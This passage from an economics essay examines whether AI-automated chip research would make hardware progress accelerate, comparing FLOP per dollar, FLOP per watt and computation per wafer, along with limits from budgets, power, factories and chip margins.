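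Forethought's essay combines three measures of chip technology. It defines the loop as producing better chips from the same number of factories, which suggests measuring computation per wafer. Its evidence for acceleration is the five doublings of FLOP per dollar. It measures the remaining room for improvement by energy efficiency, which it estimates could rise about 100-fold with current technology and a million-fold in total. Each measure suits a different constraint, so a high *r* for FLOP per dollar does not show that progress would accelerate all the way to the energy limit.

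*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) begins with the software loop, in which AI improves the algorithms that produce better AI. Its baseline model holds computation fixed and so needs no measure of chip progress, but its general rule also works for chips. The rule uses elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. A modeller multiplies the elasticities along each feedback loop and adds the products, and progress accelerates if the total is greater than 1. For chips, 1% better technology changes the yearly improvement by 1 − β percent directly, and by another λ percent through the additional researchers. The total is greater than 1 when λ is greater than β, the same threshold as above.

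### Money, power, factories and time

A fixed budget is only one possible limit on the number of AI researchers. Whichever resource is scarce, the amount of computation equals the supply of that resource multiplied by the computation each unit supports. The table gives a measure for each constraint.

| What is scarce | Measure | Recent growth | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | FLOP per dollar | 28% | 4.1 |
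| Power | FLOP per watt | 27% | 3.9 |
| Factory capacity | Density, if performance per transistor is constant | 23% | 3.4 |
| Speed of reading memory | Bandwidth per chip | 17% | 2.5 |
| Speed of communication between chips | Bandwidth of PCI Express | 12% | 1.7 |
| Speed of work that cannot be split up | Single-processor performance | 3–4% | about 0.5 |

When money is the limit, the budget has to cover both hardware and electricity. The growth in computation per dollar of total cost is approximately the average of growth in FLOP per dollar of hardware and growth in FLOP per watt, weighted by their shares of the cost, if the price of electricity stays the same. A B200 costs about $8,000 a year over a four-year life, plus $1,200 for electricity, so hardware makes up 87% of the total and electricity 13%. If FLOP per dollar of hardware grows by 41% a year, the average from 2023 to 2025, and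 FLOP per watt by 27%, then

combined growth = 0.87 × 41% + 0.13 × 27% = 39%

This gives an *r* of 5.8, compared with 6.0 for hardware alone. But the shares change over time because hardware gets cheaper faster than computation gets more efficient. After ten years at these rates, electricity would make up 38% of the cost and combined growth would fall to 36%. Combined growth would eventually approach the slower growth rate of efficiency. Servers, networking and buildings would add to the capital cost and delay this shift.

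When a data centre cannot get a bigger grid connection at any price, power limits its computation whatever its budget. A site with 100 megawatts can run about 59,000 B200s at 1.7 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. Suppose a new chip performs as well as a B200 but costs twice as much and needs half the power, including its share of the overhead. Including electricity, it costs $16,600 a year instead of $9,200, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets 45% less computation. At the 100-megawatt site, the same chip doubles computation. It would therefore appear as a decline in a series for FLOP per dollar and as a doubling in one for FLOP per watt.

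If factories are the limit, prices drop out and computation per wafer is the relevant measure:

FLOP/s per wafer = wafer area × yield × density × (FLOP/s per transistor)

When wafers are scarce, a rising cost per transistor does not slow the loop as long as someone is willing to pay. The *r* of 3.4 for density is a reasonable first estimate, but it assumes that performance per transistor stays constant, which it may not. From the H100 to the B200, 8-bit performance per square millimetre of logic silicon rose by only 14%. If the two chips are about two years apart, that is 6% a year, with an *r* of 0.9. Counting the switch from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic raises growth to 41% a year and *r* to 6. One generation is not enough to establish a trend, but it suggests that the loop could depend heavily on changes in number format, and developers can't keep reducing the number of bits indefinitely.

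The lower rows of the table apply to research that depends on how fast one piece of work finishes. Memory bandwidth, for example, limits how fast one AI researcher can think, and the speed of a single processor limits a simulation in which each step needs the result of the previous one. If this kind of work limited all chip research, *r* would be about 0.5, and automation would not make progress accelerate. The true value is probably higher, because designers turned to parallel computing after 2005 and research on single-processor speed must have grown more slowly than chip research as a whole.

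Most research needs a mixture of these. If more parallel computation can partly replace faster processors, the *r* of the combination is a weighted average. With equal weights for FLOP per dollar and single-processor speed, it is 2.3, well above the threshold. If neither can replace the other at all, the measure that improves more slowly determines *r*. The slides by Davidson and colleagues make the same distinction for labour and capital. They say that unlimited capital allows unlimited output if the two can replace each other, but that labour limits output if they are strict complements.

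Chip research also needs test wafers, measuring instruments and laboratory time, which computation can't supply. Davidson's model therefore reserves some research tasks for physical equipment. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. In the simple loop above, effort reaches 100 times its starting level when FLOP per dollar has risen 100-fold. The shortage of equipment would slow progress well before then, and if it became severe enough, none of the chip measures would predict the speed of research.

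### Which limit applies in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues named power, capital and broader economic growth as possible constraints on future computation. Capital and economic growth limit what companies can spend, so FLOP per dollar is the better measure if either is the constraint. FLOP per watt is better if power is scarce. The choice between the two measures hardly affects the loop, since their values of *r* are 4.1 and 3.9.

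Epoch AI's figures on computing capacity suggest that budgets were still growing fast. The world's 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a continuous rate of 96%. If performance per dollar of new chips continued to grow by about 41%, the remaining 55 percentage points came from higher spending. This is a rough comparison, because it combines the growth of all installed capacity with the performance per dollar of new purchases, but it does show that assuming a fixed budget was a simplification. In the equation for the loop, a growing budget makes k rise over time, so progress can speed up even if *r* is below 1, because investors' increased spending adds to the effect of better chips.

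Spending cannot grow faster than chip production for long without simply raising prices. In 2023, Davidson estimated how fast production could expand if the world tried hard, using several comparisons:

| Comparison | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6–18% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% |
| Munitions production during the Second World War | 20–45%, in most countries |
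| Number of factories, if it doubled in the time it takes to build one | 14–35% |

His central estimate was 22% a year, and he said he would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%. None of the comparisons is a close match. A car factory could switch to munitions, but chip production depends on specialized machines and a long supply chain. TSMC can also increase its revenue by taking customers from its rivals, which the industry as a whole cannot do.

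The 55% growth in spending on AI chips is above the top of Davidson's range, but it doesn't refute his estimate, because AI chips can take over factory capacity that used to make other chips, as Davidson already suspected in 2023. This can't continue once AI chips use most of the factory capacity. If production then grew by 22% a year and computation per wafer by 23%, in line with density, the yearly output of computation would grow by 45%, doubling about every 18 months. This is roughly half the recent growth rate of computing capacity.

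Memory could become scarce before logic chips do. Epoch AI found that memory's share of component spending has risen, which could be a sign of scarcity if it reflects higher prices, or could just mean that chips carry more memory. FLOP per dollar therefore seems the best default for the years immediately after 2026, adjusted for memory and the share of peak performance that chips achieve. It should be replaced by FLOP per watt wherever the grid connection is the limit, and by computation per wafer once AI chips can no longer take capacity from other products.

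### Buyer's price or production cost

In a model with a fixed budget, the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on the price it pays, so S = k × A should use the buyer's price. The law of motion describes what research achieves, so *r* should be estimated from production costs. Prices can also fall because a seller accepts a lower margin, without any technical discovery.

The two measures can differ widely over short periods. For the change from the H100 to the B200, spread over two years, *r* is 5.5 using the buyer's price and 0.7 to 3.5 using the various estimates of production cost. A single pair of chips is too little evidence for a forecast, but a modeller who used the buyer's figure would count a cut in Nvidia's markup as a return to research.

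A lower gross margin can still speed up the loop a great deal. The price is five times the production cost at a margin of 80% and twice the cost at 50%, so a fall from 80% to 50% would let the same budget run 2.5 times as many AI researchers. With λ = 1, chip progress would immediately become 2.5 times as fast. But this can happen only once, and it doesn't affect whether progress accelerates afterwards. It could also leave chip companies less money for their own research.

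Google pays close to production cost for its TPUs. Nvidia could also run AI researchers at cost, on chips it kept for itself, if its suppliers had spare capacity. When factories are full, Nvidia has to give up a sale for each chip it keeps, so using a $32,000 chip costs it $32,000 in revenue, even if the chip cost only $6,400 to make.
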